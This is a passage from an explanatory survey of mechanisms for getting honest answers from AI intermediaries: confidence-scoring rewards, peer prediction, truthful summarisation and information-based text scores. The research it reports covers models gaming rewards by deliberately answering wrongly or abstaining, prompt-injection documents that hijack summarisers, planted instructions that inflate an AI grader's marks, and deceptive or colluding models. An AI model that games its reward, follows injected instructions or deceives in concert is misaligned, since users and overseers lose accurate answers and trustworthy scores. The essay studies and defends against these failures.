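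The results are more modest on unfamiliar tests, where the RLCR model's stated confidence was off by 21 percentage points on average (a calibration error of 0.21). The best separate confidence rater came close, at 0.24. The RLCR model was also sometimes highly confident in several contradictory answers to the same question. An assistant trained on hotel reviews might therefore state well-founded probabilities about hotels but poor ones about ferry timetables.

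### Answering wrongly on purpose

Adding a scoring rule to the reward can encourage deliberate errors if the rule's weight is too high. A model that receives only the quadratic score can earn a perfect result by giving an answer it knows to be false and stating a confidence of zero. RLCR prevents this because an honest attempt earns *p*², which is never less than the zero earned by a deliberate error. If the quadratic loss counts double, an honest attempt earns *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. Using the logarithmic rule instead, without doubling the loss, makes an honest attempt earn less than zero whenever *p* is below about 0.65.

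Tan and colleagues tested whether models discover this. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus quadratic loss (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the quadratic loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
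| Correctness minus logarithmic loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Quadratic loss alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Under the faulty rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. This isn't always a fault in an intermediary, because a user may prefer "unknown" to an answer with a 30% chance of being right. Doubling the loss in effect makes abstaining the better choice when the chance of being right is below one half. But on a set of difficult maths problems, the same reward cut accuracy to practically zero, although the model trained on correctness alone solved about half of the easy ones. The model trained with the doubled loss had evidently stopped attempting the problems. On an easier set of maths problems, doubling the loss did almost no harm, so one successful test doesn't show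 that a reward is safe.

The choice also matters among rewards that don't encourage deliberate errors. In theory, reporting honest confidence is the best strategy under all of them, but they differ in how heavily they penalize a small overstatement compared with an equal understatement. Tan and colleagues found that the trained models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. An operator whose users suffer more from false confidence than from needless caution could choose a reward that penalizes overstatement more.

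*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also scoring the confidence a model states during its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on RLCR to train models to reason about a distribution of answers. Reinforcement learning may be unnecessary if the assistant chooses from a fixed list and the developers know the right choice for each training case. In that case, *Narrow Decision Models* applies the scoring rule directly, which aims at the same optimum without the noise of sampling answers.

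*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes RLCR as an incentive for calibration rather than a guarantee of it, which seems right given the results. The reward covers only questions whose answers the developers know, so Friedl and colleagues' theorem about hidden facts still applies. Damani's and Tan's groups also worked with models of at most 7 billion parameters and answers that a program could mark right or wrong.

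Neither group included a commission. If an operator added a small bonus for sounding sure, say 0.2 × *q*, because confident answers sell more rooms, the side-payment formula implies that the best stated confidence would be 0.1 above the true one. The experiments did not test whether a trained model would learn to add that 0.1.

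## Scoring reports when no answer key exists

A scoring rule compares a report with an outcome, but much of what an intermediary passes on has no recorded outcome. For example, no official source settles whether a hotel is noisy or whether a web page describes a storm warning fairly. *Peer prediction* instead scores a report by how informatively it agrees with other reports on the same matter.

### Why plain agreement fails

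Suppose two sources check claims about hotels, and half the claims are true. One source judges 90% of the claims correctly and the other 80%, and their mistakes are independent. The simplest rule, *output agreement*, gives each source 1 point whenever their answers match. If both are honest, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so each averages 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 points per claim. If both always answer "true" without checking, they always agree and each get 1 point per claim.

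The rule therefore pays sources more for doing no work. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues note in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) that such payments could do harm, because they give people who would have told the truth anyway a reason to misreport.

### Forecasting another source's report

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the original peer-prediction method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). The designer turns each report into a forecast of what another source will report, and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. In the example, the other source has a 0.74 probability of calling a claim true when the more accurate source finds it true, and a 0.26 probability when the more accurate source finds it false. The designer therefore treats the more accurate source's answer "true" as a forecast of 0.74. Under the quadratic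 rule, an honest answer has an expected loss of 0.19, compared with 0.42 for a lie.

According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020), this was the first mechanism to make honesty a strict equilibrium without verification. In an *equilibrium*, nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy, and in a strict one, anybody who does so loses. But a game can have several equilibria. If both sources always answer "true", the forecast of 0.74 comes true every time and the loss is only 0.07, so they do better than honest sources. Shnayder and colleagues cite a proof by Jurca and Faltings (2005) that with two sources, one yes-or-no question and no information except their answers, any payment scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

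Miller's method also requires the designer to know how the sources' findings are related. Dražen Prelec removed this requirement in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) by asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of guests call hotel B noisy, but guests predicted on average that 20% would. "Noisy" then earns ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41, and "not noisy" earns ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. A guest who was kept awake expects to earn more by answering honestly, because they take their experience as evidence that others were kept awake too, and so expect "noisy" to be more common than the average guest predicts.

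The truth serum has drawbacks for an intermediary. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that its guarantee needs a very large number of people to answer each question. Later versions work with small groups. The method also needs respondents to predict each other's answers, and web pages don't come with predictions of what other pages contain.

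### Subtracting the agreement that anyone could get

Dasgupta and Ghosh solved the problem for yes-or-no questions by using several questions. Their rule gives 1 point if two sources agree on the same claim, and subtracts 1 point if one source's answer to a second claim matches the other's answer to a third. The sources don't know which claims will be used for the bonus and which for the penalty. Always answering "true" produces as much agreement across different claims as on the same claim, so it scores zero.

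| What the two sources do | Agreement on the same claim | Agreement on different claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both check and report honestly | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Both always answer "true" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always answers "true" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both check and report the opposite | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Both repeat the hotel's own advertising | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

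The rule also rewards effort. A source that checks nothing earns 0 points on average, so checking a claim is worthwhile if 0.24 points are worth more to the source than the effort of checking.

The fourth row ties with honesty, so the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule isn't strongly truthful in the strictest sense. Shnayder and colleagues use a slightly looser definition, which allows a tie when everyone relabels the answers in the same way. By that definition, the rule is strongly truthful for yes-or-no claims with positively related findings.

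With more than two possible answers, the rule can reward vagueness. If one guest would give a hotel two stars, another guest is more likely than usual to give it one star. If both guests agree to write "one" whenever they mean one or two, they match more often and earn more. Shnayder and colleagues looked for this pattern in 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave one another. The condition that rules out the pattern held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more than three.

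They therefore proposed the *correlated agreement* mechanism, which also counts two different answers as agreeing if they tend to occur together. The designer needs to know only which pairs of answers do so. The mechanism is informed-truthful (no strategy earns more than honesty, and uninformed strategies earn less), but it can't always distinguish similar answers. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that honesty is strictly best if no two answers tend to occur with exactly the same set of answers. If "very good" and "excellent" do share the same set, a guest can swap them without earning less.

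### Outside interests and shared shortcuts

These results assume that a source cares only about the score. Shnayder and colleagues exclude a reviewer who wants to send more business to a restaurant, but a commission creates exactly that motive. Suppose a source finds that a claim in favour of hotel B is false, but would gain 7 by calling it true. The lie reduces its chance of agreeing with an honest source from 0.74 to 0.26, so each point must be worth more than 7 / 0.48, or about 15, to deter it. If hotel B pays both sources, they can tell the same lie and lose nothing.

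The last row of the table shows another way to defeat the rule. Suppose neither source checks anything and both repeat each hotel's advertising. Their answers match on every claim but vary from one claim to the next, so the subtraction doesn't remove the agreement. They earn 0.50, twice as much as honest sources. Shnayder and colleagues attribute this objection to Gao and colleagues (2016), who pointed out that people may coordinate on something easier to observe than what the designer wants to know. The theorems don't cover this case because they assume that each source can observe only its own finding.

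Gao and colleagues suggested checking a random fraction of the reports against the truth. If the advertising is right 60% of the time, a source that stops repeating it and honestly reports its own findings raises its accuracy from 60% to 90%. But if the other source keeps repeating the advertising, the honest source's score falls from 0.50 to 0.08. If the designer checks 5% of the reports, the bonus for a correct one must exceed 0.42 / (0.05 × 0.3) = 28 points to make up for that loss. Peer prediction can therefore reduce the number of checks but not eliminate them.

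Experimental evidence is mixed on whether people find these better-paid equilibria. Shnayder and colleagues cite two studies from 2014, one with strong evidence that people do and one in which uninformed play didn't appear to be a problem. The second study had many possible answers, which makes coordination harder.

### Scoring web pages by what other pages support

*Truthful Text Summarization* (TTS) is the method that Jiang and colleagues built to make pages compete for a place in a summary. It works as follows:

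1. A search retrieves documents for the user's question, and the system divides them at random into two groups.
2. A language model summarises each group and splits each summary into atomic claims.
3. For every claim, a model decides whether each document supports it, contradicts it or takes no stance.
4. The system scores each document on the claims from the other group, using the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, and averages the result over the claims and the other documents.
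5. The system drops every document that scores below a threshold and writes the user's summary from the rest.

Because the claims come from the other group, authors cannot choose the questions on which the system judges them. Otherwise, hotel B could fill its page with undisputed facts, such as its address, and get agreement on those.

Under the method's assumptions, the expected score from comparing two documents is

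*2π(1 − π) × both documents' coverage × both documents' informativeness.*

Here π is the share of claims that are true, and 2π(1 − π) is the chance that exactly one of two randomly chosen claims is true. *Coverage* is the probability that a document takes a stance on a claim. *Informativeness* is the probability that it supports a true claim minus the probability that it supports a false one, so a source that is right 90% of the time has an informativeness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and one that is right 80% of the time has 0.6. With full coverage and π = 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24, as in the table.

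If the more accurate source reverses a quarter of its stances, its informativeness falls to 0.4 and its score halves to 0.12. An honest page that covers only half of the claims also scores 0.12, so the score doesn't distinguish an incomplete page from a partly dishonest one. A page whose text is unrelated to the facts scores 0 on average.

The factor 2π(1 − π) lowers honest sources' scores when most claims are true. If 95% of the claims are true, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.095, and the two honest sources score only 0.046. If every document supports every claim, all of them score exactly 0, the same as if their authors had colluded without checking anything. A system with a fixed threshold above zero would then drop every document even though they all agree, so its operator would need a fallback for such questions.

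### What the tests found

Jiang and colleagues tested TTS on 1,100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 1,299 from ClashEval, which tests how models handle false documents. They used another language model to check whether each summary answered the question correctly.

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary of all documents | 25.1% | 15.6% |
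| Prompt asking for majority claims only | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Filter that keeps claims with majority support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| TTS | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The method cost about $0.07 per query at commercial prices. That is a lot for a free search engine, and Jiang and colleagues suggest running it on a sample of queries to build reputations for the sources.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on how the tests were built. For each question, a language model wrote seven documents: four faithful paraphrases of a reference answer, one correct but very brief answer, one deceptive document, and one containing a false answer with embedded instructions to hijack the summariser. The ordinary summary did so badly because it often adopted the false answer, even though most of the documents were right. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash shared this weakness with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the small model that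 ran the pipeline. On 300 of the Natural Questions, Flash got 22.7% right with an ordinary summary and 66.7% with TTS. A newer model that ignored embedded instructions would probably score higher with an ordinary summary and gain less from TTS.

On Natural Questions, the faithful paraphrases scored about 0.11 on average, the hijacking document 0.03 and the deceptive one 0.02. With a threshold of 0.06, the system could separate the paraphrases from the other two well. However, the correct but brief document averaged 0.04, so the system would usually drop it too. An author who knows the answer therefore does better to write a long page.

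Another test used a pool with four documents that contradicted every claim. A score based on agreement with the majority gave these documents about 0.93 out of 1 and the truthful ones less than zero. TTS gave the four less than 0.001 and the truthful documents about 0.03. Accuracy on the questions was 74.2% with TTS and 9.5% with the majority score.

This demonstrates the subtraction well, but it is an easy case. A document that takes the same stance on every claim scores zero by arithmetic alone, however few claims there are. The useless documents also lowered the scores of the truthful ones, because each score is an average over all the other documents. Jiang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.01 for this test. At the main tests' threshold of 0.06, the truthful documents would typically have failed too, so an attacker who can't get its own pages into the summary may still be able to push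 truthful pages out.

They also tested the method on 43 questions using real web pages, with hijacking instructions added to one inaccurate page per question. TTS answered 65.9% correctly and an ordinary summary 46.3%, a difference of about eight questions. The deceptive pages scored 0.047 on average, barely less than the truthful ones, which ranged from 0.049 to 0.065. The method caught crude hijacking here, but it hardly separated honest pages from plausible falsehoods. About 23% of the dataset's labels were doubtful, which may have made the comparison less reliable.

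### How many claims the guarantee needs

Honesty gives a source the highest expected score, but an author who wants a place in the summary cares about the chance of clearing the threshold. A strategy with a lower average and more variation can sometimes have a better chance. Jiang and colleagues deal with this by letting the number of claims grow until luck no longer matters. The number they require to keep any gain from substantial dishonesty within a tolerance ε is at least

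*9 / (2g²) × ln(2v / ε),*

where *g* is the margin between a source's expected score and the threshold, and *v* is what a place in the summary is worth to the author. With a margin of 0.05 and a tolerance of 5% of that value, this is 1,800 × 3.69, or about 6,600 claims. A normal summary contains perhaps a few dozen.

Even 6,600 claims would protect only against gross dishonesty. When an honest source scores about 0.107, as in the tests, a margin of 0.05 corresponds to reversing 47% of its stances. Covering a source that reverses a quarter of them requires a margin of about 0.027 and roughly 23,000 claims. The formula is a worst-case bound, and the tests separated most kinds of source with far fewer claims. But at realistic margins, Jiang and colleagues' formula doesn't support their statement that a moderately large number of claims is enough.

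A site's scores could reach these numbers over thousands of queries, which is a better argument for long-run reputations than cost savings. However, the theorems cover only a single query, and Jiang and colleagues leave repeated queries to future work.

They also prove that honesty is strictly best with as few as three claims if the chance of inclusion rises linearly with the score and inclusion is worth the effort. In practice, though, small differences in score would barely change the chance of inclusion. Scores can range from −1 to 1, so the chance can rise by at most half a percentage point for each 0.01 of score. An honest document with a score of 0.107 would then get in about 55% of the time, and a deceptive one with 0.016 about 51% of the time. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for rules with a stronger property, where honesty gives at least as good a chance as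 any other strategy of exceeding any given threshold. Such a rule would suit a summariser better.

### Copied pages and shared errors

TTS assumes that documents' stances on a claim are independent once we know whether the claim is true. Copied pages violate this assumption. Suppose we score five honest documents, each with an informativeness of 0.8, alongside two copies of an invented article that supports half of the claims and contradicts the rest, without regard to the truth. Each copy gets 0.50 for agreeing with the other and nothing from the honest documents, so it averages 0.50 / 6 = 0.083, which passes a threshold of 0.06. With four copies and three honest documents, the copies average 0.25 and the honest documents only 0.107.

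The four documents that contradicted everything don't test this attack, because the copies vary their stances from claim to claim. The attack would also be easy, since Hotel B could have a language model rewrite one flattering article for four travel sites.

Jiang and colleagues reply that the system can remove near-duplicates before scoring. This helps with close copies, but pages can share an error without sharing wording, as when ten journalists rely on the same mistaken press release. A filter strict enough to catch rewritten articles might also merge honest ones. In the main tests, the four faithful documents were themselves paraphrases of a single text.

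A related problem arises when the majority is out of date. If ten travel sites list hotel B's pool as open and the hotel's own page says the pool closed on Monday, the ten sites score higher. Jiang and colleagues accept this limitation because their method uses only the relations between sources. They suggest giving more weight to sources with a good reputation. This would help, but the operator would have to judge in advance which sources to trust.

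The whole method relies on the operator in this way and disciplines only the sources. The operator controls the search, the model that assigns stances, the threshold and the final summary. It could leave hotel A's best reviews out of the search, or write a slanted summary of reliable documents, and the scores would not reveal it.

### Scoring the models themselves

A designer can also apply peer prediction to the models that write the answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, do this with several participating models and a separate, often much smaller model that they call the *expert*. The expert doesn't judge the answers. It only estimates how likely one participant is to give a particular answer, with and without seeing what another participant wrote. The participant whose answer the expert sees earns

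*ln(probability of the other answer, given this one) − ln(probability of the other answer alone).*

If seeing the first answer raises the probability of the second from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the score is −0.69. The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert. The prompt also includes both participants' answers to three earlier questions to help the expert learn how their answers are related.

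Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium if the participants and experts agree on the probabilities of all possible combinations of answers. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score, because the expected score measures how much information one answer carries about another, and distorting an answer can't add information. But participants can do equally well by all reversing their answers in a way the experts understand, since this can preserve the information. Honest answers can also earn good scores when they are false, because participants that all learned the same popular misconception in training will predict one another's errors.

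Models with different training won't agree on all those probabilities. A further theorem shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts, all drawn from the same population. The number required depends on how far their probabilities can diverge. If the theorem's two limits on divergence are both set to 1, with a tolerance of 0.1 in the score, four possible answers and 95% certainty, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. The main training experiment had four participants and one expert, so the theorem doesn't support its results.

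### Training on the peer score

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas, such as maths, medicine and law, and used the correct answers only to measure the results. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score. Four copies of the original model, one of them told to deceive, wrote these answers. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has only 135 million parameters. The training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on the grades of a *model judge*, a language model that rates answers directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

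Remarkably, such a weak model can supply a useful training reward. But the experiment hardly tests whether the score holds up under optimisation, though Qiu and colleagues read the result as a sign that it does. They computed the scores on a fixed set of answers before training began, so the model being trained could not try new answers and learn what raises the score. And because three of the four copies were honest, a reward for resembling the majority might have worked too.

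In separate evaluation tests, the method still distinguished honest from deceptive answers without an honest majority, when the participants came from different model families and included equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. It also worked on a model that ordinary training on human feedback had made misleading, without any instruction to deceive.

In these tests, model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked with experts less than a hundredth of the participants' size. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror who can't solve the case alone and has to rely on an informant. An honest informant therefore helps the juror a great deal, and a dishonest one does obvious damage.

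The advantage of small experts is less consistent than this suggests. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, the honest version of Qwen2.5-3B scored higher than its deceptive version on 80% of questions. With Qwen2.5-3B as the expert, the honest version of Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on only 44%. Qiu and colleagues also compared scores with the correctness of individual answers. The correlation was 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters, −0.16 for an expert with 7 billion, and 0.24 for a judge with 7 billion. A designer who knows the answers to a few questions should therefore test several experts on them before relying on any, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

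The correlation between average peer scores and average accuracy also depends on the subject. It was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Questions about hotels or the news resemble general knowledge more than mathematics, so the method as it stands is a doubtful choice for most intermediaries.

### When several models deceive

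Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover a participant that deceives alone. They tested group deception by varying the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored less than the honest participants, but when there were two or three deceivers, they scored more than the honest participants. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, a participant still gained on average by switching from deception to honesty, whatever the others did. Comparing honest and deceptive participants' scores directly gave mixed results when three of the four were deceptive.

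These deceivers had the same instructions but didn't coordinate their lies, so collusion could be harder to detect. It could also arise without an operator arranging it. If an operator trains its assistants on booking revenue, they may all learn to praise hotel B for the same reasons, and each one's answer will help predict the others'. A designer scoring such an assistant against its peers should choose models from operators that hotel B doesn't pay.

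## Scoring a whole written summary

The scores so far apply to a probability, a short answer or a stance on a single claim. But a booking assistant's user reads a paragraph, which mixes facts with emphasis and leaves things out. A designer can score the paragraph by turning it into a list of yes-or-no answers and applying a proper scoring rule to them, or by measuring how much it shares with an independent *reference text* on the same subject.

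### Turning prose into answers

Wu and Hartline (2024), in *ElicitationGPT*, extracted answers from students' reviews of each other's homework. The instructor had reviewed the same submissions, and those reviews served as the truth. The method works as follows:

1. A language model reads all the instructor's reviews for one assignment and lists the points they raise, such as whether a proof's base case is correct.
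2. For each submission, the model records whether the instructor's review agrees or disagrees with each point.
3. The share of submissions with a "yes" on a point becomes the *prior*, the probability that someone who hadn't read the submission would give.
4. The model reads a student's review and records "yes", "no" or nothing for each point.
5. A proper scoring rule compares these answers with the instructor's, and treats silence as a report of the prior.

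For hotels, the designer would need trusted summaries of many hotels. Suppose 20% of them call the hotel noisy. The V-shaped rule, with its bend at the prior, then gives these scores:

| What the assistant's summary says | Hotel is noisy | Hotel is quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 1 | 0.375 |
| Quiet | 0 | 0.625 |
| Nothing about noise | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An assistant that has read the reviews earns 0.625 for a quiet hotel and 1 for a noisy one, so the rule gives the higher score for the less common finding. A designer should use the formula from *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, by Lu and colleagues, because the yes-or-no version printed in *ElicitationGPT* swaps the two scores for wrong answers. With the swapped scores, an assistant that hadn't read any reviews could average 0.575 instead of 0.5 by calling every hotel quiet.

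### What the proofs cover

Wu and Hartline assume that, on each point, an author either knows the answer or knows nothing beyond the prior. Under this assumption, they prove that an honest text earns the highest expected score if the model reads it perfectly. Lu and colleagues replace perfect reading with a weaker condition, that the model misreads a stance less than half the time, whatever the wording.

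Another theorem shows that, however well or badly the model reads, an author who knows nothing about the case can't score better on average than by writing "I don't know". The model reads the author's text without seeing the reference for that case, so any trick in the text can only produce a fixed list of answers, and no fixed list beats the prior on average. Direct grading by a language model lacks this protection. When Wu and Hartline asked GPT-4 to grade the reviews, an instruction planted in them raised the grades by 0.10 to 0.14 on a 0-to-1 scale, even though the prompt warned of such attempts.

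The theorem about ignorant authors doesn't cover an author who has read the reviews and knows how the model misreads. If the model takes "dozens of guests had a good stay" to mean that most guests were satisfied, an operator can use that phrase for any hotel it wants to sell. Yes-or-no answers also lose the probabilities. "Most guests had a good stay" is true of both hotel A, where 80 in 100 did, and hotel B, where 60 in 100 did. The list would need a more precise point, such as "more than 70 in 100 guests had a good stay", to tell them apart.

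### Matching the score to human marks

Wu and Hartline tested the method in three university classes with 12 to 24 student reviewers each. They ranked the students by average score and measured the rank correlation with the instructor's ranking (1 means the same order and 0 no relation). The most consistent version scored only the two topics with the most points, to keep students from earning marks with easy remarks about length or typing errors. Its correlation with the instructor's ranking was 0.63 to 0.65 in all three classes, while the correlation for GPT-4's direct grades ranged from 0.43 to 0.84.

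With so few students, many of these differences could be due to chance. The choice of reading model had a larger effect. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.18 in one class and to 0.11 in another, mainly because GPT-3.5 was worse at drawing up the list of points.

A proper rule can still reward things that nobody cares about, so Lu and colleagues fit the rule to an instructor's marks. Each point has six adjustable scores, one for each combination of the three possible reports and the two possible truths. They use a program to find the scores that best match the instructor's marks while keeping honesty the best strategy. On individual reviews, the fitted rule's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the instructor's marks, against 0.29 for a plain average of V-shaped rules. In one assignment, the fitted rule gave considerable weight to whether the algorithm's logic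 was correct and very little to whether the submission was well structured.

This offers a solution to the weighting problem from the first section, where a rooftop pool counted as much as a 20-point gap in guest satisfaction. A designer could fit the rule to the user's loss instead of an instructor's marks. But the method set six values for every point using only about 23 reviews per assignment, so anyone using it should check the fit on new texts. Both studies also used only homework reviews, where instructors state their opinions more plainly than hotel guests do.

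### An official record of the advice

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes a similar conversion for paid advice of any kind. The adviser writes freely. Before paying, the client converts the text into an official record under published rules, which define what counts as evidence, what the client wants and how payment works. The record contains the claims, the passages cited for them, the assumptions and any forecasts. Unsupported persuasion stays visible to human readers but doesn't enter the record. If payment depends only on the record, the adviser earns the same amount for any two faithful wordings of the same advice.

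Under this scheme, advice may influence the client's decision but must not influence the assessment used to score that advice. For example, a booking assistant's summary may persuade the user to choose hotel B, but the program that later judges the stay must not read that summary, because the assistant would then partly determine its own score.

Let ε be the largest difference, in the probability of any result, between the actual grading and a grading that ignores the assistant's own report. Let *L* be the gap between the highest and lowest payment. Della Penna proves that such leakage reduces the advantage of honesty by at most 2*L*ε, and that no smaller bound holds in general. Honest advice therefore remains best if

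*extra payment for honesty > outside gain from steering + 2Lε.*

With payments between 0 and 100 and ε = 0.05, leakage can reduce the advantage of honesty by up to 10. Commissions add 7 to the required margin, so an honest report must earn at least 17 more than a steering one. If it earns less, multiplying all payments by the same factor can make up the shortfall only when the original advantage is more than 10. For example, an advantage of 12 leaves 2 after leakage, and multiplying all payments by more than 3.5 raises that 2 above the 7 from commissions. If the advantage is only 8, the possible loss from leakage exceeds it at any scale, so no increase is enough.

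The proposal is theoretical, and the paper suggests experiments but doesn't run them. Della Penna acknowledges that the conversion can discard useful nuance and that small changes in the published rules can alter what a model detects. Using separate prompts for the adviser and the grader doesn't make them independent if the same model answers both. Tests can reveal leakage but can't show that it is small, so a designer needs safeguards built into the system, such as random noise in the grading.

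### Rewarding shared information

A designer with an independent reference for each case can do without a list of points. *Mutual information* measures how much one text reveals about another. If *x* is the assistant's text and *y* the reference, it is

*I(X;Y) = the average of log [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))],*

where *p*(*x*,*y*) is the probability of the two texts occurring together. For unrelated texts this equals *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*), so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

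Suppose each text only says which of two hotels is better, both verdicts are equally common, and the two texts agree 80% of the time. The mutual information is then 0.19, using natural logarithms. If the assistant reverses a random quarter of its verdicts, agreement falls to 65% and the mutual information falls to 0.05. If it always names the hotel with the higher commission, and commissions are unrelated to quality, the mutual information is zero. Reversing every verdict leaves the mutual information at 0.19, a loophole this measure shares with peer prediction.

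The *data-processing inequality* explains why rewording can't increase mutual information. If someone produces a new text *X*′ from *X* without another look at the sources or the reference, then

*I(X′;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).*

To see why, count the information that *X* and *X*′ together carry about the reference in two different orders:

*I(X;Y) + I(X′;Y | X) = I(X′;Y) + I(X;Y | X′).*

The vertical bar means "once we know". The second term on the left is zero, because someone who has the original learns nothing more about the reference from a rewording. The last term can't be negative, so *I*(*X*′;*Y*) can't exceed *I*(*X*;*Y*). Padding, flattery and a more confident tone therefore can't raise the true quantity, but adding a missing fact from the reviews can.

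### Two estimates

Nobody can calculate this quantity exactly for prose, because that would require the probability of every possible text. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, compare several estimates. One of them, called GEM, uses a language model to calculate

*log p(y|x) − log p(y),*

which is the log-probability of the reference with the assistant's text in the prompt, minus the log-probability without it. It has the same form as Qiu and colleagues' peer score. If the assistant's text raises the probability of each of 100 tokens in the reference from 0.20 to 0.25, the score is 100 × ln 1.25 = 22. The designer needs a model that reveals the probability of every token, which some commercial services don't offer.

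The other estimate needs only yes-or-no answers from a model. The model splits the reference into statements and checks whether the assistant's text supports each one. It then does the same with references from unrelated cases. The score is

*share of the matching reference's statements supported − share of the unrelated references' statements supported.*

The subtraction removes credit for sentences like "guests praised the friendly staff", which fit almost any hotel. This score estimates a different measure of shared information, based on differences between probabilities instead of logarithms, but the data-processing inequality still applies.

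We can try this on the two summaries from the first section, assuming that neither supports anything in the unrelated references. If the reference lists all six facts about the hotels, the score equals the recall, which was 2/6 for both the honest summary and the steering one. If the reference leaves out the pool and the equal prices, the honest summary scores 2/4 and the steering one 1/4. Whoever writes the reference therefore decides which facts count, so the operator shouldn't supply it. The score also doesn't penalize inventions, such as a false claim of free breakfast when the reference doesn't mention breakfast, so a designer should also check the summary's claims against the sources.

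Errors in the estimate let an assistant raise its score by rewording a summary, even though rewording doesn't change the true value. If the average score is always within ε of the true value, a rewording can gain up to 2ε, because the score could be ε too low for the original and ε too high for the new version. With a true value of 0.30 and ε = 0.05, the original could score 0.25 and the rewording 0.35. The limit on errors must hold for every rewording an assistant might find, including odd texts on which the model is least reliable. The designer can't measure ε directly because the true value is unknown.

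### Twelve ways to distort a text

Xu and colleagues therefore tested the scores on seven datasets. Three contain peer reviews, two from peer grading and one from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Two contain summaries, 800 of news articles (SummEval) and 50 of hotel reviews (SPACE). Of the last two, one contains long answers to general questions and the other contains answers to medical questions. Four of the seven include numerical ratings by people, which the researchers used to check whether each score ranks texts as people do. They then distorted texts from all seven datasets.

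| Degradations, which should lower the score | Manipulations, which shouldn't raise it |
|---|---|
| Substitute a text about another case | Rephrase the text |
| Delete every other sentence | Add empty filler sentences |
| Delete every other sentence and have a model fill the gaps | Make the opinions more favourable |
| Write a new text from a fragment, such as a headline and first paragraph | Make the opinions less favourable |
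| Compress the text, for example to a tenth of its length | Hedge every claim |
| Reverse the overall verdict | Overstate every claim |

Not every distortion applies to every dataset, so there were 37 degradation tests and 30 manipulation tests. A score failed a degradation test if it didn't fall significantly, and failed a manipulation test if it rose significantly. The table compares three information scores with four model judges, which were also given the reference.

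| Score | Correlation with human ratings, news summaries | Same, three other datasets | Degradation tests failed (of 37) | Manipulation tests failed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.14 | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Matching minus unrelated, whole texts | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Matching minus unrelated, by statement | 0.21 | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
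| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| Judge: GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |

On every dataset with human ratings, the best judge agreed with those ratings more closely than any information score did, but the judges failed most of the manipulation tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 of these tests as a judge. The statement score, which used the same model to check statements, failed none, so its resistance to manipulation comes more from the method than from the model.

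A score that never changed would also have no failures in the 30 tests, so that record needs careful interpretation. The whole-text version is close to such a score. It failed 15 degradation tests, and on the medical answers it didn't drop significantly even when half the sentences were missing. The statement score failed only three, so it does respond to lost information. But all the distortions were fixed in advance, and no model searched for new ways to raise the score, as one might in training.

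### The results for summaries

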